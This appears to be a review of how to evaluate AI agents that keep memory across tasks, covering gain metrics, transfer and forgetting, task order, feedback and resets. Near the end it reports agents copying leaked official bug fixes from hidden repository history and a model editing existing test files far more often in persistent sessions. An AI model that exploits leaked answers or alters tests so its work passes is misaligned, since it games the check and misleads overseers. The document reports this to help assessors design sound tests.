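Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest gain. ACE, which updates a playbook of lessons after every task, cost twice as much and achieved about a third of that gain.

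The average of 25.4% depends heavily on sales forecasting, without which it would be about 16%. Calculated from the published totals, Sonnet's normalised gain was 71% on sales forecasting, between 23% and 25% on database questions, radio monitoring and bug fixing, 7% on survival forecasting and 3% on poker. Sales forecasting is also the domain where the agent's working folder survives between tasks, so the agent can keep old sales data that the retailer's system discards.

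Memory sometimes made performance much worse. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets) when it started each hand fresh, but only 115 when it kept a notepad.

The intervals are wide, and they reflect only variation between stateful runs, because Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless baseline just once. The baselines seem to vary a good deal too. GPT-5.4's stateless total on survival forecasting ranged from 0.38 to 1.38 out of a possible 3.24 across four memory systems, although none of them carried anything between tasks in these runs. Some of that variation may come from differences in the software, but an assessor who copies this design should repeat the stateless runs.

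### Does full history really beat memory systems?

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), groups this finding with other controlled studies in which added memory did not help. Full history clearly outperformed ACE and GPT-5.4's notepad average, but not Mem0. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and full history had almost identical gains overall, and on the database questions Mem0 gained 12.9 points out of 40 while full history gained 8.3.

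Suresh and colleagues, at Microsoft, ran GPT-5.4 on the same forty database questions in a different harness. It answered 39% correctly with no memory, 61% with full history and 70% with a memory system that stores short lessons after each task. Accuracy was 73% when a second agent also checked those lessons against the database before storing them. The intervals for full history and the basic memory system are ±11 and ±16 points, so it is uncertain which is more accurate. Their order reverses under the benchmark's own formula, which rewards using fewer queries. Full history scored 21.4 and the basic memory system 20.0, because the agent needed only 3.0 queries per question with full history, compared with 5.6 with the memory system.

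The stateless agent scored 8.6 in this harness and 5.5 in the original tests, with the same model and the same number of questions. The baseline and the gain both depend on more than the model.

The measured benefit of memory also depends on the control. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 346 rounds, and every memory set-up beat the same harness with no memory. But many harnesses have built-in memory, and adding another memory system to it lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. A developer choosing a memory product needs a control that keeps the built-in memory, while a safety assessor who wants to know what experience adds needs one with it turned off.

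On 25 November 2026, the project's leaderboard still listed only the same twelve combinations, so the benchmark's results cover only models from the first months of 2026. The leaderboard's figures differ slightly from those in the paper. On the leaderboard, full-history Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Code both have a gain of 24.1%, and ACE has 7.7%.

### Better answers, faster answers and cheaper answers

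A model can improve on one measure but not on another. In Bajaj's Formula 1 test, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 74 of 174 questions correctly with its full history, a modest gain over the 65 to 67 in three runs without the history. Its queries per question fell sharply, from more than four to 1.07, but the cost rose from about $4.50 to $9.92 because the model had to read an ever longer history. GPT-5.6 Terra showed a larger gain in accuracy, from 63 correct answers to 87. Bajaj ran each model only once with its history, on a single database.

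Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, found a similar difference on machine-learning research. Agents worked through streams of three to five related tasks, with 30 minutes per task to write code, run experiments and choose a final solution. The researchers scored the final solution from 0 to 100. They also measured efficiency on the same scale by averaging the best score so far over the 30 minutes, so a good solution scores higher the earlier it appears.

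| Model | Stateless final score | Gain in final score | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

All five agents worked more efficiently with accumulated state, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions. Agents with accumulated state led by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through the time limit and by 1.2 points at the deadline.

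Most of the advantage of keeping state came from reaching a working solution sooner. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 produced their first one about nine minutes earlier when they kept their state. When Qin and colleagues measured time from the first working solution and subtracted its score, no agent retained an advantage, so there was no sign that experience made the agents better at improving a solution afterwards.

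The two strongest models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had the least room to gain, which may be why their final scores did not rise. Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once, so differences of a point or less mean little. Still, the results for these two models suggest that a stateless test with a generous time limit would have given about the right final score. A test with a short limit would have underestimated what the same agents could do with experience.

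### Stability and plasticity

An agent may improve because it reuses old knowledge in a changed situation or because it adapts quickly to the new one. Asawa and colleagues split normalised gain into two parts to distinguish these two causes. They divide each stream into *variants*, blocks of tasks with the same conditions. For example, the questions before the database migration form one variant and those after it form another.

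- **Stability** is the gain on the first task of each variant, when the agent has no feedback on the new conditions and must rely on what it knew before.
- **Plasticity** is the gain on the remaining tasks of each variant, when the agent has had some feedback and can adapt.

They weight each part by its share of the tasks, so that the two add up to the normalised gain.

Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest stability. Full-history agents and Claude Code had the most plasticity, while ACE and full-history GPT-5.4 had almost no stability. An agent with almost no stability may perform well for weeks and then do no better than a fresh agent on the first day after a change.

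These labels need care because the stability figure is based on very few tasks. The database stream has two variants, so only questions 1 and 21 count towards stability, and on question 1 the agent has nothing to remember. If an agent gained equally on every question from the second onwards, stability would account for less than 3% of its total gain. A small stability term may therefore reflect the number of variants more than the agent itself. The term also usually measures how well old knowledge transfers to new conditions, not whether the agent still remembers the old ones. Poker is an exception because two of the three opponents return later in the stream.

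Asawa and colleagues' examples of failure are more informative than the averages. In sales forecasting, an agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and switched to a flat forecast of about 230 a year. After the next round of feedback, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years. It had years of sales history but reacted each time to the latest result. Asawa and colleagues call this a failure of stability.

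One reported example of a plasticity failure comes from survival forecasting. On the fifteenth dataset, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The dataset could not describe 28 of these groups, but earlier studies contained evidence about the traits that defined them. The agent decided that these groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same estimates. One could equally call this a failure of stability, since the agent did not use what it had already seen.

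### Forward transfer, backward transfer and forgetting

Research on neural networks has a more complete way to describe learning over a sequence of tasks. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) test a network on every task each time it finishes learning one. The results form a matrix in which R(i, j) is the score on task j after learning task i. The score on task i before any learning is b(i), which for an agent is the stateless score.

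Here is an invented example with three tasks and scores out of 100:

| Tested | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any task | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| After task 1 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| After task 2 | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| After task 3 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

*Forward transfer* is the effect of earlier tasks on later ones, calculated as the average of R(i−1, i) − b(i) over every task after the first. Task 1 raised the score on task 2 from 30 to 50, and the first two tasks raised the score on task 3 from 40 to 50, so forward transfer is (20 + 10)/2 = 15.

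*Backward transfer* is the effect of learning later tasks on the scores for earlier ones. For T tasks, it is the average of R(T, i) − R(i, i) over every task but the last, where R(T, i) is the final score on task i and R(i, i) is the score just after the agent learned it. The agent scored 60 on task 1 and 70 on task 2 just after learning each, and both scores were the same at the end, so backward transfer is 0.

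*Forgetting* is the best score the agent reached on a task minus its final score on that task. The agent's score on task 1 rose from 60 to 80 and then fell back to 60, so forgetting is 20 points. On task 2 it is 0. Average forgetting is therefore 10 points, although backward transfer is 0.

The average gain in a task stream equals forward transfer, as long as each task is scored before the agent learns from it. An ordinary stream never returns to task 1, so it would show a gain of 15 and miss the fall in task 1's score from 80 to 60. Detecting that fall requires a warm-start test of every task after each step of the stream. For forty questions, the full matrix of scores needs 1,600 tests after learning instead of 40, which explains why few agent benchmarks report it.

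Researchers do not always define backward and forward transfer the same way, so two papers can report very different transfer for identical results. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), a test of image recognition, calculates backward transfer as the average of the scores below the matrix's diagonal, without subtracting anything. In the example above, that gives a backward transfer of 70 instead of 0. The same approach gives a forward transfer of about 47 instead of 15.

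### What a single score hides

*Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts these measures to agents whose model stays fixed while their memory changes. Its framework, SeqMem-Eval, reports accuracy on the stream and on held-out tasks, which the agent never uses to update its memory. It also retests old tasks with later versions of the memory to measure backward transfer and forgetting.

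The paper, published in May 2026, reports results for two models. The table gives the accuracy of the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on calls to programming interfaces (APIBench) and on engineering exam questions. AWM stores workflows, G-Memory organises past experience in a graph, and ExpeL writes lessons from successes and failures.

| Memory | APIBench, stream | APIBench, held out | Engineering, stream | Engineering, held out |
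|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 67.8 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| AWM | 73.9 | 65.0 | 50.5 | 53.1 |
| G-Memory | 80.8 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 57.3 |
| ExpeL, one attempt per task | 70.6 | 66.7 | 53.6 | 58.3 |
| ExpeL, several attempts per task | 82.0 | 73.3 | 67.2 | 54.2 |

On APIBench, G-Memory raised accuracy on the stream by 16 points but did not improve it on held-out tasks. Its memory may have helped only with tasks much like those it had recently seen. On the engineering questions, it raised accuracy by about one point on the stream and seven on held-out questions, so the gain on one set does not predict the gain on the other.

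The last two rows show how easily extra attempts can be mistaken for learning. Letting ExpeL try each engineering question several times raised its accuracy on the stream from 53.6% to 67.2%, but it did slightly worse on held-out questions than the version with one attempt. Most of the apparent gain over the agent without memory came from having more chances to answer. Similarly, the two main settings in *Continual Learning Exam* allow either one submission per level or a second one after feedback, so the median improvement of 5.3 percentage points between them measures the value of feedback and a retry, not of experience from earlier levels.

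Memory systems also use more computation. G-Memory used about 13 times as many tokens as the agent without memory, and DC-RS, which rewrites a sheet of advice before each answer, used 36 times as many. As with LEGO-Prover's library, some of the benefit may come from the extra computation.

Dong and colleagues retested agents on a task immediately after it had prompted a memory update. Accuracy usually rose by less than five points and sometimes fell. The agents had stored something about the task, but not what they needed to solve it.

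Two of the framework's other measures need a control that it lacks. One is the drop from an agent's best running average to its final one, which Dong and colleagues interpret as unstable memory. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, six of eight memory methods with Qwen3-8B reached their lowest running average at or just before the end. Such different methods are unlikely to have all failed at the same point, and harder problems late in the stream would produce the same pattern. Subtracting the running average of the agent without memory would show whether the drop comes from the memory or the problems.

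The other is forgetting, which generally increased as the agents processed more tasks. Chance alone can produce this increase, because the measure compares the latest result with the best of all the results so far. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, whatever its memory contains. Its measured forgetting would average 25 points after two tests and about 47 after five, although it had forgotten nothing. An assessor can estimate how much of the measured forgetting is due to chance by repeating the tests with a frozen copy of the memory.

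## How do task order and feedback change the result?

The same agent can get very different scores on the same tasks when they come in a different order. Suppose it solves task A 50% of the time in either position, but learns something from A that raises its success rate on task B from 30% to 80%. Its mean score is then (50 + 80)/2 = 65% with A first and (30 + 50)/2 = 40% with B first.

A stateless control doesn't remove this effect. An agent that starts each task fresh averages 40% in either order, so the gain over it is 25 points with A first and zero with B first. An assessor who ran the tasks only with B first would see no learning. Studies of agent memory typically run only one order, though forty tasks can be ordered in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways.

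### How large are order effects?

The main reason for using a single task order is that each new order requires rerunning the whole stream, including every memory update and retest. Dong and colleagues used one order for most of their experiments for this reason.

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web-browsing tasks, in both the usual order and shuffled orders. Researchers usually run the tasks in numerical order, which goes roughly from easy to hard. In two of the three sequences the paper plots, success without memory started at around 75% and fell below 40% after task 150. ReasoningBank, a memory system that stores lessons from successes and failures, raised average success by 1.5 points in the usual order, which could be chance, and lowered it by 4.5 points in shuffled orders. Losing the benefit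 of a good order could explain a gain of zero, but not a loss, so some of the stored lessons must have done harm.

Order can also change which method looks best. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only the order of five learning episodes. One skill-writing method performed best in the original order, another in the reverse order, and a simpler memory method in a third order.

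Some of the variation between task orders is luck, because an early success or failure changes what the agent stores and therefore how it handles later tasks. When Ye and colleagues ran the same order three times on 180 WebArena tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Measuring the effect of order therefore requires repeated runs of each order. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.8 points from task order and 1.1 from randomness in the model's output. If the two are independent, order accounts for nearly three quarters of their combined variance.

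Effects were smaller in other experiments. In *Bayesian-Agent* (2026), reordering 80 tasks changed the total by one success. The system keeps a running estimate of how often each skill works, and the order of a given set of results doesn't change that estimate. Order can still matter, because an early failure may prompt the system to change a skill, which affects later tasks. But the agent scored 100% on two of the three benchmarks in both orders, so half of the tasks could not show an improvement.

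It is also hard to predict which task order will help. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) tests a system that speeds up agents by predicting their next step. On ALFWorld, its accuracy with memory was 38.0% when similar tasks were grouped and 42.4% when they were shuffled, possibly because shuffling gave it more varied examples early on. Without memory, accuracy differed by less than a percentage point between orders on five of the six benchmarks.

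### Random order and easy-to-hard order

Random task orders show how an agent does on average when the order is not controlled, but a few of them will not show how bad or good the result can get. Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Lie of the Average* with image classifiers that learn new categories in stages (class-incremental learning). Six categories in three stages give 90 possible sequences, few enough to test them all. Accuracy differed by up to 20% between the easiest and hardest sequences.

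Researchers in that field usually test three to five random sequences and report the mean and standard deviation. Three random sequences have only a 1 in 30 chance of including the hardest of the 90, and Lai and colleagues found that using three badly underestimated the spread. They recommend testing one sequence that should be easy, one that should be hard and one random one. They build the easy and hard sequences from the similarity between categories, since accuracy tended to be higher when neighbouring stages contained similar categories.

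The 20% figure may not apply to agents, because these classifiers update their weights and can overwrite earlier learning, and because the 90 sequences also differ in which categories the classifier learns together. The recommendation still applies. For an agent, the easy order would put the tasks it can learn something from before the tasks that require that knowledge, and the hard order would reverse this.

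Like the dependency ordering in ContinualSkillBench, an easy-to-hard order shows what an agent can learn under favourable conditions. Early successes give the agent something reliable to store. This order, like a compositional stream, is useful for arguing that an agent can't learn something, but it will probably overstate what an agent gains from requests that arrive in no particular order.

### Chronological order

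Chronological order most closely matches deployment, and for some tasks it is the only fair choice. In a software project, for example, the code from June already contains the fixes from May, so an agent given a June bug first may see the solution to a May bug before being asked to fix it.

*SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) contains 273 bug-fixing tasks from eight Python projects. Within each project, easier tasks come first, based on how long a person would need, and tasks in the same difficulty class are in date order. All 50 tasks from the web framework Django are in the easiest class, so they are entirely in date order. The mathematics library SymPy has 25 easy and 25 medium tasks, so an easy bug can come before a medium one that is older.

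The first results were inconclusive. Pass rates were mostly below 8.5%, and memory either made no difference or slightly lowered them. Joshi and colleagues attribute much of this to grading software that did not fit the tasks, which probably filled the memory with failed attempts. The fixes for different tasks also had little text in common, with an average similarity of 0.18 on a scale where identical fixes score 1, although half of the Django tasks changed files that other tasks also changed.

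Asawa and colleagues use a cleaner version in Continual Learning Bench. Their coding stream takes nine bugs from one project and then ten from another, with each set spanning at most a year. This order also tests whether, after the switch, the agent can stop relying on what it knew about the first project.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays the news one day at a time. The agent starts on 24 December 2025 with 330 questions about events up to 28 March 2026, all after the models' training data ends. Each simulated day brings new articles, and the agent can search them, revise its forecasts or move on to the next day. Once a question's date has passed, the correct answer appears in the agent's files. For each question, the agent gives probabilities for up to five outcomes. A confident correct forecast scores 1, no forecast scores 0, and a confident wrong one scores −1.

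GPT-5.5 did best in the simulation, where its top answer was correct on 24.8% of questions. It got 31.2% right when Goel and colleagues gave it each question separately, one day before the answer was due. The same articles were available by then in both setups, so the agent had failed to make full use of news that arrived gradually. But separate questions also forced it to work on every one, whereas in the simulation it chose where to spend its effort, so the order in which the news arrived can't explain the whole 6.4-point difference.

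Another experiment shows more directly how an early mistake can persist. All the agents started with the poor initial forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest model. None of them raised its score to zero by the end of March, even though they could see as answers came in that their forecasts were scoring below zero. Memory still helped overall, since all three models tested without it did worse.

History supplies only one order, so a chronological test says nothing about how the agent would do if events had unfolded differently.

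### An order the agent chooses

Letting the agent choose its tasks shows whether it can find useful experience for itself, which it would need to do if it chose its own work in deployment. But agents then do different work. Voyager's exploration runs in Minecraft had this problem, and FutureSim has a milder form of it, because every agent gets the same questions but decides which to forecast and when. Qwen3.6 Plus forecast only 36.7% of them. A low score can therefore mean poor learning or too little effort.

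A fairer test would let each agent choose what to practise and then score all agents on the same fixed tasks. The score would reflect both how well an agent chose and how well it learned.

### Scoring each task before the agent learns from it

Whatever the task order, a benchmark should score the agent on each task before giving it any feedback on that task. Otherwise, a second try with hints looks like learning from earlier tasks. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this rule *score-then-update*. It comes from prequential evaluation in statistics, which uses each new item first as a test and then as training data.

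For each task in the stream, their procedure has four steps:

1. The agent makes 16 separate attempts, all with the same accumulated state.
2. The share of successful attempts becomes the score for that task.
3. The agent receives feedback and updates its context, its weights or both.
4. It makes at least one more round of 16 attempts at the same task. These add experience but never count towards the score.

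The stream's score is the average first-round success rate across its N tasks, S = (p₁ + … + p_N)/N, where pⱼ is the rate on task j. Using 16 attempts makes each pⱼ more precise than a single pass or fail. The procedure measures only whether earlier tasks help with later ones, because the agent never returns to a task after moving on.

### Context, weights or both

Mirtaheri and colleagues used this procedure to compare keeping experience in the model's context with keeping it in the model's weights. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on 109 tasks in four environments, running each environment's tasks in five random orders. The tasks were 22 bugs in the Python library xarray, 21 file-management tasks in simulated apps, 22 measurement tasks in a simulated laboratory, and 44 faulty queries to a financial database.

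The agent can learn through context, by reading records of its past attempts before each task, or through weights, by training a small add-on to the model after each round. One training method, reinforcement learning, makes the model more likely to repeat attempts that scored above the round's average. The other, self-distillation, trains the model to imitate the predictions it makes when it can also see a successful attempt or the feedback. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the five task orders.

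| Method | xarray | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation only | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Past successes in context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Past successes and reinforcement learning | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

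Putting past attempts in context accounts for most of the improvement and requires no training. Adding reinforcement learning raised the mean by another 2.2 points, but the change ranged from −0.6 to +6.7 across the five task orders. It also raised the mean under all four rules tested for choosing which attempts to keep, by 1.1 to 6.3 points, which is better evidence that it helps.

The results for single orders vary far more than these averages suggest. The next table shows three of the context-only methods. "Best attempts" keeps the best attempt from each round, even if it failed.

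| Environment and method | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps, stateless | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 56.2 | 60.7 |
| Apps, best attempts | 76.8 | 66.4 | 46.4 | 58.6 | 64.6 |
| Laboratory, stateless | 17.6 | 16.2 | 15.3 | 15.6 | 13.4 |
| Laboratory, successes, drop oldest when full | 54.8 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| Laboratory, successes, stop adding when full | 54.0 | 56.2 | 46.0 | 54.8 | 55.1 |

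On the app tasks, the same method gained 20 points in the first task order and lost 11 in the third. A researcher who tested only one of these orders could have concluded that memory helps a great deal or that it does harm, depending on the order.

Chance events early in a stream can evidently matter as much as the task order. The methods in the last two rows differ only in what happens when the space for past attempts runs out, which it never did in the laboratory, so the rows are in effect two runs of the same method on the same five orders. In the third order, one scored 24.4% and the other 46.0%. Running each of the five orders only once cannot separate the effect of chance from that of order.

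### When experience replaces checking

Agents with past attempts in context took fewer steps. They searched less code, looked up less documentation and explored the laboratory less, presumably because they already had the information. They also skipped checks they still needed. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted an answer without running any queries. They got more answers right than the stateless agent, but also submitted more wrong ones.

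In one app task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. In one attempt, with only its past attempts in context, it asked each of three roommates for $31.25 instead of $29.75 and finished without checking. After reinforcement learning, it worked out the right amount and read back its three requests before finishing. Across 16 attempts at this task, the agent trained with reinforcement learning succeeded in all 16 and checked the final state in 7, while the agent that had only its past attempts succeeded in 10 and checked in 1.

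Reinforcement learning restored some checking in all four environments while keeping most of the reduction in searching. Mirtaheri and colleagues do not establish that the extra checks caused the extra successes, and all the results come from one small model. Still, an assessor who observes only fresh agents could overestimate how carefully an agent works after a few dozen similar tasks.

### What feedback does the agent get?

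Benchmarks differ in how much feedback they give the agent after each task. The simplest feedback is whether the answer was correct. *StreamBench* (2024), an early benchmark with this kind of feedback, showed that it can be enough for an agent to improve. Its Self-StreamICL method saves the agent's own correct answers and uses them as examples for later questions. Self-Refine, by comparison, has the model revise its answer without learning from earlier questions. Averaged over three models, Self-StreamICL beat Self-Refine on all seven datasets, by 5 to 18 points.

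Test output is more informative than a bare "incorrect" because it shows the agent how close it came to a solution. In the Apple study, the agent learned how many of the required tests its bug fix had passed, or which requirement of an app task it had failed first.

One setting of *Continual Learning Exam* lets the agent submit a second time after rubric comments show which category it failed, but not the specific item or the correct answer. With this feedback and the extra try, Claude Sonnet 5 went from passing 27.0% of levels to 40.2%, while the stronger Claude Opus 5 went from 42.2% to 47.7%. Agents that passed more levels also unlocked more, which gave them more experience to learn from.

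Some systems use feedback to decide what to store. TokenWorth, introduced in *Learning What to Remember* (Lai, Bai and colleagues, 2026), saves only attempts that the environment has confirmed as successful, then uses later passes and failures to estimate which are worth retrieving. On LifelongAgentBench's database tasks, with at most one stored attempt in the prompt and a tight limit on output, it raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 25.2% to 65.0%, while plain retrieval of similar successes reached 33.0%. Stored successes can still mislead an agent. On the knowledge-graph tasks, plain retrieval cut the score from 30.7% to 11.3%.

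Keeping only successes helps on some tasks but not others. In the Apple study, agents that kept only successes succeeded on 78% of the app tasks, compared with 63% to 67% for agents that also kept failures, but they did slightly worse on the xarray bugs. The stateless agent solved only 13% of those bugs, so there were fewer successes to keep, and a failed attempt may still show where the relevant code is.

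Detailed feedback does not make up for a poor memory system. Ye and colleagues found that ReasoningBank often stored advice to use programming interfaces, even though the agent could only operate a browser. When they gave the system task rubrics, feedback from the environment and a clearer description of what the agent could do, it recovered 31% of the performance lost when the tasks were shuffled.

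### Feedback outside a benchmark

A deployed agent would rarely be told reliably after each task whether it had succeeded, and it would almost never get comments based on a hidden rubric. Even test results can be unrealistic feedback, because the tests that grade a bug fix in these benchmarks come from the change that originally fixed the bug and didn't exist when the bug was reported. The Apple study's agents also had 32 or 48 attempts at each task, depending on the training method, and could save a successful one, whereas a user normally wants the work done once.

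Such an agent instead gets error messages, the results of its own checks and occasional corrections from users. If a user says nothing, the work may have been fine or nobody may have looked at it. Some feedback comes much later, as in FutureSim, where a forecast made in December may have no result until March. Under these conditions, a memory system that stores only verified successes would have little to store unless it used another model as a judge. Ye and colleagues supplied the true results instead because they had found the judge's verdicts too noisy.

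However, some dangerous tasks provide clear feedback without a grader. For example, an attempt to log in to a server either succeeds or fails. An assessor testing for that kind of capability should therefore not dismiss a gain as an artefact of generous feedback. Running the task stream twice, once with the grader's verdicts and once with only the environment's feedback, would show how much of the gain depends on the grader.

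## What should be kept and what reset between tasks?

To predict how a deployed agent will behave, a test should keep whatever that agent will keep in use. To find out which part of its accumulated state matters, a test should wipe everything else. A test can keep or wipe four things:

- **The environment.** This is what the agent works on, such as a database, a code repository, the apps on a phone or a Minecraft world.
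- **The session.** This is the conversation so far, including the results of the agent's tool calls.
- **The stores.** These are the notes, skills and files that the agent keeps for its own use.
- **The weights.** These are the model's parameters, which some systems go on updating after release.

The environment and the stores can overlap, because a script that an agent saves on a computer belongs to both. In their coding tasks, Froger and colleagues kept the agent's home folder between tasks but reset the code repository to the right starting version before each one.

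### Keeping only one kind of state

If earlier tasks stay in the model's context, a later success may come from text the agent can still read rather than from anything it chose to save. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by starting each of its 204 episodes in a fresh session, with only stores such as memory records, skills and saved files carried over. The later episodes that test reuse run twice with the same prompt, tools and grader, once with access to what earlier episodes produced and once without.

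In the Hermes harness, access to these stores raised GLM-5.1's average score from 0.52 to 0.71 out of 1, and Kimi K2.6's from 0.57 to 0.73. GLM-5.1 gained 0.36 on tasks where new information replaced old, but only 0.09 on tasks that reused a multi-step procedure. Xue and colleagues also searched the logs for signs that the agent had saved and retrieved the relevant information, since a higher score could have other causes.

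*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to Minecraft, where an agent might do better simply because it still has a good pickaxe. After a practice phase, the benchmark resets the world, empties the inventory and passes on one declared component, such as a memory file or a model update. Voyager's new-world test similarly kept only the skill library. MC-EvoBench compares agents that practised on related tasks with agents that practised on unrelated tasks, on related tasks in shuffled order, or not at all.

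Practice on related tasks didn't help in either of two tool-making tests, and a small gain in a third test depended on one of five random seeds. But agents often failed to collect wood or craft basic items, and those runs ended before the agents could show any later skill, so these results are weak evidence about whether stronger agents would benefit.

At the other extreme, *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh et al., 2025) introduces AgarCL, a game that never restarts, for agents that learn by updating their weights. The table shows what these and earlier benchmarks keep.

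| Test | Environment | Session | Stores | Weights | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Wiped | Wiped | Past successes kept | Fixed | Do examples of past successes help? |
| Xue and colleagues | New task, saved files kept | Wiped | Kept | Fixed | Does the agent save and reuse what it needs? |
| Song and colleagues | Wiped | Wiped | One declared item kept | Fixed, unless the item is a model update | Does experience help in a new world? |
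| Asawa and colleagues, bug fixing | Wiped | Depends on memory system | Depends on memory system | Fixed | Can the agent reuse what it learned about the code? |
| Asawa and colleagues, sales | Working folder kept | Depends on memory system | Files kept | Fixed | Can it also build on its earlier data and programs? |
| Froger and colleagues, coding | Repository reset | Kept | Kept | Fixed | Does an unbroken session help with ordinary tasks? |
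| Froger and colleagues, assistant | Kept | Kept | Kept | Fixed | Does it still help when past mistakes also remain? |
| Qin and colleagues, main test | Workspace kept, new data | Kept | Kept | Fixed | Does everything carried over help, taken together? |
| Qin and colleagues, memory cards | Wiped | Wiped | Cards kept | Fixed | Does the content of the notes help? |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Kept | None | None | Updated or frozen | Does the agent need to keep learning? |

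### The case for resets

Resetting the environment makes tasks comparable. In the poker tasks of Continual Learning Bench, both players start every hand with 1,000 chips, so a bad loss doesn't change the stakes of the next hand. The designers can therefore measure a stateless score for each hand separately.

Resets also make results more repeatable, because every attempt at a task has the same starting point. When Froger and colleagues removed the resets, GPT-5.4's average success on coding tasks changed by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

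Without a reset, a mistake in one task can also cause failures in later ones. If a personal assistant deletes the wrong contact in task 3 and task 9 is to message that person, the agent will fail task 9 even if it is good at sending messages. Froger and colleagues ordered their assistant tasks so that a correct solution never makes a later task impossible, but an agent's mistakes are not undone. Because of this ordering requirement, only 95 of the 160 tasks that involve changing something in the apps could be combined.

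Leftover changes can instead make a later task too easy. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes a system that trains agents on phones. Because a full reset takes several minutes, the system normally just returns to the home screen between tasks, so files and clipboard contents may persist. The developers still reset the phones fully from time to time, because accumulated changes could make some tasks trivial. Even a full reset can't undo changes outside the phone, such as a post the agent has published on social media.

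### What a reset removes

Wiping the environment removes much of what an agent could build on. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists editable files, open terminals, browser history, versioned repositories and logs among the contents of a persistent workspace. In the sales tasks of Continual Learning Bench, an agent whose folder was wiped would have to rebuild its sales data and forecasting program from its notes, which might not have enough detail.

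A reset can also hide dangerous behaviour. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a configuration mistake left the official bug fixes readable in the repository's hidden history. Agents in persistent sessions found and copied the fixes during the early tasks, and by the third task they succeeded every time. Agents that started each task fresh never used this exploit. This is only one pilot run, but it shows how an agent can find a weakness on one task and exploit it on the next, which a test with full resets cannot detect.

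In the main results, DeepSeek v4 Pro edited existing test files 542 times in persistent sessions and 56 times when it started fresh. Froger and colleagues say it made these edits to accommodate its own broad changes to the code. An assessor who observed only fresh sessions would have seen far fewer of them.

A session can also lose information without an official reset, when the software summarises old history. DeepSeek v4 Pro normally wrote much less per coding task in a persistent session than in a fresh one. In the two tasks after each summary, its output rose from 29% to 46% of the fresh-start level, probably because it had to work out again what the summary left out, but its success rate did not recover. Assessors should therefore record when summaries happen, even in tests that nominally keep the whole session.

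### Reinforcement learning without resets

Robotics researchers have debated resets for much longer. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, usually over thousands or millions of attempts from similar starting positions. A simulator can restore the starting position instantly, but with a real robot someone has to put the objects back. *Leave no Trace* (2017) proposed teaching the robot a second behaviour that returns everything to the start. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) pointed out that open-world settings provide no reset, and found that standard methods did not learn the intended behaviour without one.

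Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, built a benchmark to measure how much resets had been helping. It has six simulated tasks, such as closing a door or inserting a peg, and resets the environment only once every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, typically about a thousand times less often than in ordinary training.

With frequent resets, a standard method scored 1.00 on inserting the peg. Without them, the same method and three methods designed to work without resets scored between 0 and 0.02. But on closing the door, one of the three methods matched the score of 1.00 achieved with frequent resets, and another scored 0.98 on moving a mug, compared with 0.80 with frequent resets.

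Resets help because they undo the agent's work. A robot that has closed a door has to open it again before it can practise closing it. Sharma and colleagues showed this with two simulated animals by increasing the gap between resets from 1,000 steps to 200,000. A running cheetah did much worse at first, but a small change to the learning rule fixed this, because the cheetah can keep practising by running further. The same change did not fix the problem for a fish that had to reach a target, because the fish had to leave the target before it could try again.

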